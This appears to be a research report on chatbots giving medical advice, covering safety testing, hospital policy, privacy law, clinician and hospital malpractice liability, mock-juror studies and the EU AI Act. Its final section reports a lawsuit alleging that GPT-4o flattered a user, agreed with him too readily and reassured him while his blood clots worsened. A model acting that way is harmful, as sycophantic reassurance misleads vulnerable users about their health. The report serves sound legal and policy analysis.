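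Developers have started to test for this. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health when it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. Anthropic reports results for harmful requests made over several turns separately from results for single requests. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from context instead of an explicit request, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests. Those results cover many kinds of harm, including fraud and violence, so they are weak evidence about drug advice. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests a health safeguard over hundreds of messages.

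A classifier that runs separately from the model could help because it could apply the same rule to message 400 as to message 1, however the conversation had developed. It would need the relevant history, which could be a short list of the user's medicines and conditions that the chatbot carries forward and checks before every answer about a drug.

### What a hospital can do

A hospital can see from its network logs that a ward computer connected to ChatGPT, and it can block the site. The connection is encrypted, so the logs don't show what the doctor typed unless the hospital installs software on its computers to capture it. Even then, the hospital would have to separate clinical questions from rotas and emails, and it would get false alarms. A doctor using mobile data on her own phone leaves no trace on the hospital's network. No published study seems to have measured how much clinical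 use this kind of monitoring catches.

Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue that bans are likely to drive use underground, where the hospital has no oversight. They propose harm reduction, an approach from drug policy that accepts that people will take risks and tries to reduce them, for example through needle exchanges. Hospitals would offer an approved tool and require staff to verify its output. The article relies on invented cases, not a trial, but the Atlanta survey gives it some support, since most of the clinicians surveyed used AI without an endorsed tool.

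An approved tool also addresses confidentiality. In one of Moëll and Sand Aronsson's invented examples, a specialist pastes the details of a rare case into a public chatbot on her phone. She has removed the name, but the combination of symptoms, results and background could still identify the patient. OpenAI tells clinicians not to enter identifiable patient information, even in ChatGPT for Clinicians, without a signed agreement under US health privacy law. Individual clinicians can sign an agreement for their own accounts, but a hospital that wants a single agreement and central controls for all its staff needs ChatGPT for Healthcare.

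An approved tool can also log each question, the answer, the model version and what the clinician did next. The hospital could then look for patterns, such as answers about colchicine that regularly leave out its interaction with clarithromycin, and re-run old questions before it moves to a new model. Doctors who feel watched may go back to using chatbots on their phones, so the log will probably capture more of their use if the hospital uses it to find faults in the tool and tells staff so.

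### The costs to privacy and access

Every improvement in detection requires the developer to process more of what people write. A topic filter has to examine every message, and a user profile needs months of them. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the entries in its users' memory without an explicit request, and that it tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. This is bad for privacy and could also make a safety check worse. For example, a woman who once asked about a racing heart might get advice for years as if she had a heart condition.

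Some privacy protections are available. The Microsoft team removed names and contact details automatically, then had a model summarise each conversation, so that no researcher read the original text. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under her control. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps conversations in Copilot Health, its health product, separate from the rest of Copilot and doesn't use them to train its models. But this separation could reduce safety if a user describes her operation in the health section and then asks the ordinary chatbot, which can't access that conversation, for a weightlifting routine.

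Restrictions also reduce access when people have the fewest alternatives. According to OpenAI, most health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and users in underserved rural areas of the United States send nearly 600,000 health messages a week. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about personal symptoms rose in the evening and at night. A chatbot that answers "ask your pharmacist" at two in the morning should at least say which symptoms can't wait until the pharmacy opens.

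## When does the clinician answer for a chatbot's error?

A clinician is liable for a chatbot's error if a reasonably careful colleague would have caught it and the clinician's failure to catch it injures the patient. It matters little in law that the mistake began with ChatGPT. No court seems to have ruled on a clinician's use of a general-purpose chatbot yet, so this rests on ordinary malpractice law. Juries may apply that law unevenly, because in experiments mock jurors were harder on doctors who overruled software that turned out to be right.

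### Following, ignoring or never asking

A claim against a doctor who used a chatbot is an ordinary negligence claim, and the argument is usually about the standard of care. In the United States, each side hires medical experts and a jury decides which to believe. In Germany, the court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Courts in both countries used to look mainly at what doctors customarily do, but they now tend to ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances.

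Those circumstances include the information the doctor had at the time, according to Duffourc and Gerke in *Generative AI in Health Care and Liability Risks for Physicians*. Once the doctor has read a chatbot's answer, it is part of that information, and either side in a lawsuit can use it.

The doctor who prescribed methotrexate daily on a chatbot's advice would almost certainly lose on this point, because the chatbot's answer doesn't excuse her mistake. She would have a better defence if the chatbot had been wrong about something obscure and most careful doctors would also have believed it.

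In 2023, Duffourc and Gerke thought that a doctor might breach the standard of care simply by relying on output she couldn't evaluate. They expected that if generative AI became common, especially with FDA authorisation, relying on a wrong answer would be a breach only if she should have known it was wrong. Many more doctors use chatbots now, but the FDA still hasn't cleared a general-purpose chatbot for medical use, so American law is probably somewhere between those positions. A patient's lawyer would also show the jury OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT isn't for diagnosis or treatment. Courts treat a drug's label as evidence of careful practice, and they might treat a disclaimer the same way.

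A doctor may ignore a chatbot's advice, and she isn't liable if her own decision met the standard of care. Her decision is harder to defend if the advice was both conventional and right. For example, if ChatGPT suggested a blood clot in the lungs and she sent the patient home without a test, she can't easily argue that nobody would have thought of it.

A court would judge a doctor who never consulted a chatbot much as it would have judged her before chatbots existed.

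### One dose, eight outcomes

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered eight scenarios in which a doctor receives advice from medical AI. The advice either matches the standard of care or departs from it, it is either right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor either follows or rejects it. According to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that under current law a doctor is liable only if she departs from the standard of care and an injury results.

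Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI tool to help set her chemotherapy dose. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) turned the example into an experiment, in which the standard dose is 900 milligrams every three weeks and the unorthodox dose is five times as much.

| AI advises | Right for her? | Doctor | Dose given | Result |
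|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | Yes | Follows | 900 mg | No injury |
| 900 mg | Yes | Rejects | 4,500 mg | Injury, doctor exposed |
| 900 mg | No | Follows | 900 mg | Injury, doctor protected |
| 900 mg | No | Rejects | 4,500 mg | No injury |
| 4,500 mg | Yes | Follows | 4,500 mg | No injury |
| 4,500 mg | Yes | Rejects | 900 mg | Injury, doctor protected |
| 4,500 mg | No | Follows | 4,500 mg | Injury, doctor exposed |
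| 4,500 mg | No | Rejects | 900 mg | No injury |

The AI's advice does not change the doctor's liability. A doctor who gives the standard 900 milligrams is protected even if the larger dose would have saved her patient, and a doctor who gives the 4,500 milligrams the AI recommends can be held liable if it does harm. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. Patients would then lose the benefit of AI in the cases where its advice is better than ordinary practice.

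That drawback is smaller with a general chatbot, at least for doses. If ChatGPT recommends five times the usual dose, it has probably made a mistake, so following the standard of care protects the patient as well as the doctor.

Telling whether advice is standard is also harder than the table suggests. In the colchicine example, ChatGPT gave a conventional answer for the patient the doctor described, but she had left out his antibiotic. The standard of care depends on the actual patient, so she would be exposed to liability even though the advice looked standard. She would also fall below the standard, without following any bad advice, if ChatGPT's plan left out a follow-up test that any careful doctor would order and she left it out too.

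### What mock jurors do

Tobia and colleagues tested whether lay people judge doctors this way. In March 2020 they gave each of 2,060 American adults one version of the cancer case, and they kept the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. The patient was harmed in every version, so the versions match the four injuries in the table. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

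Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German physicians, because German courts depend on medical experts. Higher scores are better for the doctor.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Under the legal rule | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, followed | Protected | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
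| Standard, rejected | Exposed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unorthodox, followed | Exposed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unorthodox, rejected | Protected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip on a seven-point scale.)

Participants applying the legal rule would have favoured whichever doctor gave the standard dose. But the American participants in 2020 preferred the doctor who followed unorthodox advice to the one who rejected it and gave the standard dose. In the later samples, those two doctors scored about the same. Every group judged the doctor who rejected correct conventional advice most harshly. Lay people therefore seem to give credit both for standard care and for following the software's advice.

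Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting conventional advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the samples differ, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the later sample.

These ratings are weak evidence about ChatGPT in particular. Participants read about a hospital tool in routine use, and in 2020 they also learned that it had all the necessary regulatory approvals. A doctor who followed an unapproved chatbot on her own phone might not be judged as favorably. Participants also didn't hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, as they would at a trial.

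A team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University presented two cases in which a patient or family sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682) on a scan. Each participant saw one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided against the radiologist.

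| Role of the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's legal position barely improved when the AI agreed and clearly worsened when it disagreed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and forget that it makes errors. Telling people the AI's error rate largely removed the effect of its disagreement in the brain bleed case but made much less difference in the cancer case.

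A doctor who overrules a chatbot might face this penalty without the evidence that softens it. Radiology software does one job, so its maker can measure how often its alarms are false. Nobody could give a jury the equivalent figure for ChatGPT, because its accuracy depends on the question and on how the doctor worded it. But many jurors will have seen ChatGPT make a mistake and may be less impressed by it. No one seems to have run the experiment with a general chatbot.

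The team's next study suggests that it matters when the doctor consults the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist if the scan was read only once, after the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A doctor using a chatbot would do the equivalent by writing down her own diagnosis before asking.

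Some radiologists already feel this pressure. In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 worried about their legal position when they overrode the software. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-juror studies, warns that radiologists may order extra scans because disagreeing with the AI is too risky, and that patients bear the cost.

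### Real cases so far

Duffourc and Gerke found in July 2023 that no American court had considered liability for injuries caused by relying on AI-generated information. Six months later, Shumway and Hartman (2024), in *Medical malpractice liability in large language model artificial intelligence*, found no decided malpractice case involving a language model. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still gave the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using invented ones. Some cases may have been settled confidentially. None of the four known lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice is against a clinician.

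Professional regulators have acted a little sooner than the courts. According to HSJ (2026), a British health-service magazine, the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, received eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two, one of which is still open. The nursing regulator received five referrals over the same period, and one has gone to a full investigation. HSJ doesn't report which tools were involved, so some of the complaints may not involve chatbots or treatment.

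### The case for holding the clinician responsible

The General Medical Council (GMC) says in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. It expects whoever built, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work, but it has no power over software companies. The malpractice insurer Copic similarly tells American clinicians in *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine (Part 2)* that the licensed provider is still the one practising medicine.

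The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* says that doctors should be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. That is hard to reconcile with off-label use, since OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't suitable for diagnosing anyone.

There are good reasons to hold a doctor responsible when she relies on a chatbot's error. She has years of training that the patient lacks, and the law lets her prescribe because of it. She can examine the patient, read the record and order a test, while the chatbot has only what she typed. She is often the only person who could notice that she left something out. She also chose to ask the chatbot and chose how far to trust its answer. If "the chatbot told me" were a defence, a doctor could protect herself by asking ChatGPT before every risky decision, and would have less reason to check what it wrote.

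Doctors mostly accept that the decision remains theirs when they use a chatbot. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, interviewed 22 American generalists who had just worked through three invented cases with GPT-4. The doctors used their own knowledge to decide which parts of the output mattered, an attitude the researchers called "physician as filter." Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee GPs in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Fourteen insisted that the decision stayed with the physician. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

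Such attitudes could count against a doctor who doesn't check a chatbot's answer, because the standard of care still depends partly on what doctors normally do. If doctors normally check these answers, one who copies a dose straight into a prescription has departed from normal practice, even if many of her colleagues also use ChatGPT.

### Can the clinician really check?

The German trainees most often checked chatbot answers against guidelines and other established sources. A doctor who checks every sentence this way may save no time compared with reading the guideline directly.

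This objection is much stronger for doses than for ideas. If ChatGPT suggests a diagnosis the clinician hadn't considered, she can usually see at once whether it fits and which test would settle it. The trainees most often used ChatGPT this way. But a wrong dose looks just like a right one, so she has to look it up elsewhere, and asking the chatbot has gained her nothing.

Automation bias is a more serious problem because it is predictable, and in the Pakistani trial even training in AI didn't prevent it. Three of the German trainees admitted that a chatbot had strongly influenced them or come close to it. Several thought GPs were especially at risk because they work alone, and one said that in a hospital she would ring a senior doctor. The doctors interviewed for the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* were confident they could manage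 the risks, but their confidence is poor evidence because a doctor who accepts a wrong answer usually doesn't know she has done so.

Negligence law partly answers this objection. It requires only reasonable care, so a doctor who misses an error that most careful doctors would also have missed hasn't been negligent. But then the patient gets no compensation from the doctor and has to seek it from someone else.

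The clinician also can't see how the model reached its answer, but she can often check its claims against another source. Duffourc and Gerke overstate the problem when they suggest this opacity may make it impossible for her to evaluate the output independently, since she can't see how a laboratory analyser or a specialist reaches a conclusion either. The main difficulty is that her ability to spot a mistake depends on what she already knows, as doctors in both interview studies recognised. She is most likely to ask about the subjects she knows least well, where she is least able to catch errors.

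The Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that British professionals have limited guidance on how far they can rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation. If a rule makes clinicians responsible for the result but doesn't tell them how much checking is enough, that is decided only after somebody has been hurt. MDDUS, which defends British doctors against claims, argues in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* that AI should not transfer new risks onto them. Shumway and Hartman would change the law so that doctors and developers share liability.

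Good records would help a careful doctor. Copic expects lawyers to ask clinicians exactly how an injury happened, and advises clinicians to be able to show which tool they used, how they reviewed its output and what part it played. A doctor using her own ChatGPT account could save the conversation, but the model may have changed by the time of the trial, so an expert couldn't reliably reproduce the answer. The mock-juror studies also give her a reason to leave ChatGPT out of her notes. A note that she considered and rejected its suggestion shows careful thought if she was right, but could be the most damaging document in the case if she was wrong.

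### Could it be negligent not to ask?

Doctors are probably not negligent today if they never consult a chatbot. In focus groups held by Sara Gerke's team, 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so (Medical Economics, 2025). Copic compares AI to heart tracings and MRI scans, which were once new and which careful doctors are now expected to use.

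A duty to use AI will probably arise first for narrow tools. Jha, who studies AI in radiology, told MDedge that if software became standard for detecting clots in the lungs, a doctor who missed one without using it could be at legal risk. It would be much harder to argue that a careful doctor must consult ordinary ChatGPT, because its terms rule out diagnosis. A claim that a doctor should have used AI would be more plausible if her hospital had given her an approved tool and her colleagues used it routinely.

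The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* argues that AI isn't ready to be a dependable second opinion. That looks too pessimistic for written cases, but a court would probably want proof that patients recover better when doctors use AI before it found doctors negligent for not using it.

The patient would also have to prove causation by showing that the chatbot would have correctly answered the question her doctor would have typed, and that the doctor would have acted on the answer. Physicians in the GPT-5.4 trial often disregarded good suggestions, so the second point is far from certain.

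Patients may create a version of this problem before the law does. If a woman shows her doctor a ChatGPT answer that names the correct diagnosis and he dismisses it without investigating, he is in much the same position as the radiologist who disagreed with the AI, and she has a copy of the conversation.

### Telling the patient

The GMC considers it important to discuss AI use with patients, including its uncertainties and the other options. New Zealand's guidance calls for informed consent in specific situations. Henrietta Hughes, deputy chair of a British commission on regulating medical AI, said patients want to know when AI is used, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

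It seems reasonable for a doctor to tell a patient when a chatbot's answer affected the decision or when she entered his details into it. He can then correct what she typed. Doctors don't mention every textbook they open or colleague they phone, and a notice at every appointment would soon be easy to ignore.

It is less clear whether a doctor must tell the patient that she used a chatbot. British doctors must disclose material risks and alternatives when they seek consent, as Anil and colleagues explain, but this duty developed around the risks of treatments. A patient could argue that an unchecked dose from a chatbot is itself a material risk. The doctor would do better to check the dose than to disclose that she hadn't, because a patient's consent to the use of ChatGPT does not cover careless prescribing.

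## When does the hospital, clinic or app company answer?

A hospital usually has to pay if a doctor it employs negligently follows a chatbot's advice, even if it had banned the chatbot. It can also be at fault itself, for example if it knew staff were using ChatGPT on patients and did nothing. A company that builds a health app on a general model is more exposed to liability because the app is its own product. As with clinicians, courts do not seem to have ruled on this yet, so most of this follows from ordinary negligence and employment law.

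### Answering for an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongful act at work, whether or not the employer did anything wrong. Suppose the doctor who prescribed daily methotrexate on a chatbot's advice works at a hospital. To hold the hospital liable this way, her patient must prove that she was negligent and that she was an employee doing the job the hospital hired her to do.

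Using ChatGPT without the hospital's approval makes little difference to this claim. The hospital hired her to prescribe, and courts generally treat a forbidden way of doing an authorised job as part of the job. A delivery company, for example, can't escape a claim by showing that its driver broke its rule against speeding. The hospital would have a better argument if she had been advising a neighbour at home.

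Many American doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital usually doesn't answer for a contractor's negligence. Some courts make an exception if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital.

The claim also fails if the doctor wasn't negligent, for example because most careful doctors would have missed the same error. The patient would then have to show that the hospital itself was careless, or sue the developer.

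### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital is directly negligent if it fails to take reasonable care when setting policy, training and supervising staff, or choosing equipment. The American law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *AI in Health Care* (2026) that institutions that authorise AI tools take on a duty to make sure the tools meet the standard of care. The firm bases this on Scott Winters's complaint against OpenAI and related developments, so it is a prediction about what courts will do.

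When clinicians use AI that their hospital hasn't authorised, known as shadow AI, the argument is about what the hospital should have known. Most of the clinicians surveyed in Atlanta used AI that their hospital hadn't endorsed, and a hospital that asked its own staff would probably find something similar. Not asking is a poor defence, because negligence law covers risks that a careful hospital would have discovered.

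Causation is harder for the patient. He has to show that a proper policy or better training would have prevented his injury, and the hospital's lawyers could cite the Pakistani trial, in which trained physicians still missed errors. He would have a better argument with a simpler precaution, such as prescribing software that flags any daily dose of methotrexate. If comparable hospitals had that alert and this one didn't, he might win without mentioning the chatbot.

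### Silence, a ban or an approved tool

In the January 2025 survey of 1,005 British GPs, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI in the past year, but only 3% said their employer had prohibited it. So about four in five had been neither encouraged to use it nor prohibited from doing so. Some of them are partners who own their practice, so they were partly responsible for this lack of direction. Of all the GPs surveyed, 95% had received no professional training in using these tools at work.

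| Policy | Likely effect on use | Vicarious liability | Hospital's own negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Staff choose their own tools and accounts | Unchanged | Harder to defend as use becomes common knowledge |
| Ban | Some staff stop, others continue on their phones | Usually unchanged | A defence if the hospital enforces it |
| Approved version | Much of the use moves to a tool the hospital can log | Unchanged | New duties to choose, test and monitor the tool |

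In early 2025, so many hospitals had no policy on clinicians' use of chatbots that a hospital could have defended the lack of one as normal practice. That defence gets weaker as more clinicians use chatbots and more hospitals write policies. Having no policy is also unfair to staff, who have to guess what their employer would accept and may find out only after a patient is hurt.

A ban gives the hospital evidence that it took the risk seriously and grounds to discipline a doctor who breaks the ban. But if managers know that half the ward's staff ignore it, the ban becomes evidence that they recognised a danger and tolerated it. In the British survey, 3% of respondents is at most about 30 GPs, too few to test Moëll and Sand Aronsson's warning that bans push use out of sight. Still, a doctor who fears discipline has another reason to leave ChatGPT out of the patient's notes.

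When a hospital approves a tool, it becomes responsible for that choice. ArentFox Schiff advises healthcare organisations to test a tool against clinicians' performance before using it, and to decide in advance what level of error would make them withdraw it. The hospital then has to act on what it learns. If its logs show that the tool keeps making the same mistake and nobody warns the staff, those logs will be useful evidence for a patient who sues.

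Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe an invented case in which an approved tool fails. Software built into the hospital's record system drafts a discharge summary that lists a drug the doctors had stopped. The resident skims the summary and signs it, the patient's own doctor continues the drug, and the patient ends up back in hospital. The hospital would probably answer for the resident's carelessness. It might also be negligent itself if it had introduced the tool to save time and left residents too little time to check the drafts.

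Approving a tool is probably the best policy for patients, because the hospital can test it and correct its faults. But approval also gives a patient's lawyer the most documents to work with, so a cautious legal department might prefer that the hospital say nothing about chatbots. Courts can remove that incentive by treating silence as a failure of care once a hospital should know that its staff use them.

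Official guidance in Britain hasn't settled when a hospital, clinic or app company answers for harm. The Nuffield Trust reported in 2025 that national NHS guidance covered ambient scribes, while individual practices and integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services, set their own policies on other AI tools. GPs in its focus groups said that some boards forbade all AI and others encouraged staff to try it safely. The think tank wants national guidance that covers generative AI and clinical decisions. Until that exists, it advises practices to write protocols on patient consent, approved tools and error reporting.

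Its survey also suggests where those protocols are most needed. Among GPs under 35, 15% used tools they had found themselves, compared with 8% of those aged 55 or over. GPs in deprived areas were less likely to use AI, particularly tools supplied by their practice. About four-fifths of the GPs who used AI worried about liability, as did 89% of those who didn't, so this worry doesn't stop every GP from using it.

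Hospitals in the European Union already have a general duty on training under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A hospital might argue that it doesn't "use" a chatbot it never approved, but the argument is weaker if its managers know that staff use it and allow this.

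### Patient records in a public chatbot

A hospital can break privacy law even if the chatbot's advice is excellent. Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's discharge letter into her own ChatGPT account, gets a good answer, and the patient recovers. He has no negligence claim because he suffered no injury. But the letter has gone to a company that has no agreement with the hospital to protect it.

In the United States, HIPAA requires a hospital to have a signed agreement with a company before the company handles identifiable patient records on its behalf. The hospital must also train staff in its privacy rules and penalise those who break them, so a hospital that tells staff nothing about chatbots is in a particularly weak position on privacy. If entering a patient's records into a chatbot counts as a breach, the hospital must notify the patient and the federal government. Patients can't sue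 under HIPAA itself, though some bring claims under state law.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection and requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that processes the data for it. The hospital may have to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and patients can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. British law is similar.

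Removing a patient's name may not be enough to comply with privacy law. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe an invented specialist who gives a chatbot the details of a rare case without the patient's name, and they count this as a breach of HIPAA or the GDPR. They are probably right for a rare disease in a small town. A breach is less clear for a common illness, because both laws stop applying once nobody could reasonably identify the person.

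Removing details can also make the chatbot's advice worse. A doctor who shortens a patient's history to protect his privacy might leave out the antibiotic that makes colchicine dangerous for him. An approved version with a signed agreement lets her include the relevant details, which is a better argument for using an approved tool than any in negligence law.

### The company behind a health app

Suppose a start-up sells a symptom app that runs on a general-purpose model. The start-up writes the model's hidden instructions, decides whether the app asks follow-up questions, and advertises the app. If the app tells a woman with a blood clot that she has strained a muscle, she can sue the start-up over those choices without proving that the model's developer did anything wrong.

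The developers' rules for app builders put much of the responsibility on the start-up. An app that sent automated diagnoses straight to patients would break OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's rules. The developer could cut off the start-up's access, and the woman's lawyer could show that the start-up had ignored those rules. The breach would also make it harder for the start-up to blame the developer.

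If the start-up meets OpenAI's or Anthropic's conditions by employing doctors to review the answers, it will normally be vicariously liable for the doctors' mistakes. It would also have to give them enough time to review each answer properly, which a doctor approving hundreds an hour is unlikely to have.

Contracts can move the cost between the companies through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim. If the woman won $2 million from the start-up, and the developer had agreed to indemnify it against wrong medical answers, the start-up could recover the money from the developer. If the start-up had instead indemnified the developer, and she had sued both companies, the start-up might have to pay the developer's costs as well as its own.

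Limits on liability matter just as much. If the contract capped the developer's liability at a year's fees, as OpenAI's consumer terms do for paying users, and the start-up had paid $40,000 that year, it would have to cover the remaining $1.96 million itself. ArentFox Schiff tells healthcare organisations to negotiate indemnities for invented information and undertriage, which suggests that suppliers may not offer them automatically, and to check that their insurance covers claims over AI products.

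None of this reduces what the woman can claim, because she didn't sign the contract between the two companies. But an indemnity only helps if the company that gave it can pay, so a hospital that buys the app should ask whether the start-up has enough insurance to cover it.

An app built for diagnosis is also likely to need approval as a medical device. The EU's test is a product's intended purpose, and a symptom app's name and advertisements will usually describe a medical one. DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* overstates this test by arguing that EU regulation follows what a chatbot does, regardless of its disclaimer, but the difference hardly matters for a symptom app. In the United States, ArentFox Schiff warns that tools that diagnose or recommend treatment may also violate state licensing laws, and cites new statutes in Delaware and Tennessee.

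### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act separates providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system must manage its risks, document how it works, run a quality system and have the AI system assessed before sale. Deployers have lighter duties. The start-up is a provider from the beginning because it sells the app under its own name, while a hospital that buys the app is normally a deployer.

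Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one. It can also become one by changing the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk, which is the route that matters most here.

A hospital in Lyon that instructed its doctors to use ordinary ChatGPT for diagnosis would take on the provider's duties only if ChatGPT wasn't already high-risk, the hospital changed ChatGPT's purpose, and the new purpose was high-risk.

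The first condition depends largely on the developer's marketing. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission writes that a general system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. If OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for diagnosis in Europe, ChatGPT could already be high-risk without any change by the hospital, and OpenAI would be the provider. But OpenAI offers its health features only in the United States, so its exclusion of diagnosis is more likely to hold in Europe.

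The second condition depends on who decided on the use. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) takes the view that whoever uses a general tool sets its purpose, and so may take on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) likewise lists using off-the-shelf generative AI for a high-risk purpose as one way an organisation can become a provider.

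That reading fits the Lyon hospital, which gave an instruction, better than a hospital whose doctor breaks the rules by using ChatGPT on her own phone. The Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside that purpose, and the doctor's use looks more like misuse. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and in May the Commission was still preparing separate ones on Article 25.

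The third condition is the hardest to apply to diagnosis. Diagnostic software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment, and software that informs diagnosis usually does. But EU law lets hospitals make and use some devices in-house without that assessment, under strict conditions, so the Lyon hospital might argue that its use isn't high-risk. That argument would probably fail if the hospital used ChatGPT to rank emergency patients, because the Act separately lists emergency patient triage as high-risk.

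A hospital that adopts a general chatbot for emergency triage would probably become its provider, and one that adopts it for diagnosis might. Either would struggle to meet a provider's duties because it can't document how OpenAI trained the model. Article 25 requires the original provider to help, and the 2026 amendments added fines for failing to do so. But the original provider is excused if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. OpenAI could argue that its disclaimer does this, which would leave the hospital without the documents it needs. The hospital would be much safer buying a product whose maker accepts the medical purpose.

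The high-risk duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The EU postponed them from 2026 and 2027 partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The duties for medical devices may also shrink before 2028. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit because device law already gives equivalent protection. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that proposed changes to how medical software is classified could alter which products need independent assessment, and therefore which count as high-risk.

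Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers replace the models behind their chatbots every few months, so a hospital that relies on this exemption could lose it through an update it didn't request.

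## When does the developer answer?

A developer such as OpenAI is most likely to have to pay for bad medical advice if the injured person can trace the harm to the chatbot's design, not just to one wrong answer. No court seems to have decided such a case yet. Tech Justice Law makes the argument most fully in its complaint for Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who nearly died of blood clots after weeks in a recliner. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* repeats a description of the complaint as the first known suit of its kind, but Bloomberg Law reported that Sam Nelson's parents had accused OpenAI two months earlier of practising medicine without a licence.

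Winters makes eight claims, most of them under California law on products, negligence and medical licensing. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that ChatGPT is not designed to stand in for a healthcare provider. In court, the company would probably add arguments about its terms of use, Winters's own choices and what caused the clots.

### Defective design

California lets an injured person prove a design defect in two ways. He can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Or he can show that the design caused his injury. The maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Neither way requires him to prove that OpenAI was careless.

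Winters blames several features of GPT-4o, the model he used. It stored details of his illness and his faith and drew on them in later answers. It wrote like a companion, agreed with him too readily and kept offering next steps. Nothing interrupted the conversation as he got worse. On 10 June 2025, too dizzy to stand, he sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor showing how far away his recliner was, and it explained how to scoot back. It also allegedly told him his condition wouldn't count as serious until he had eight to ten more episodes.

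He has to show that a safer design was feasible, and he points to OpenAI's own systems, which he says scored messages for risk as they arrived and refused requests for song lyrics or instructions for making poison. This proves less than it seems to, because recognising that a tender groin after five weeks of rest could mean a clot takes medical judgement and is harder than recognising a request for lyrics.

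ChatGPT's earlier answers to Winters are better evidence. In October 2024 it told him when to see a doctor about a numb thigh, and a chart in the complaint shows such advice decreasing as he asked for more personal help. If ChatGPT could give that advice in October, OpenAI can't easily argue that it couldn't in June.

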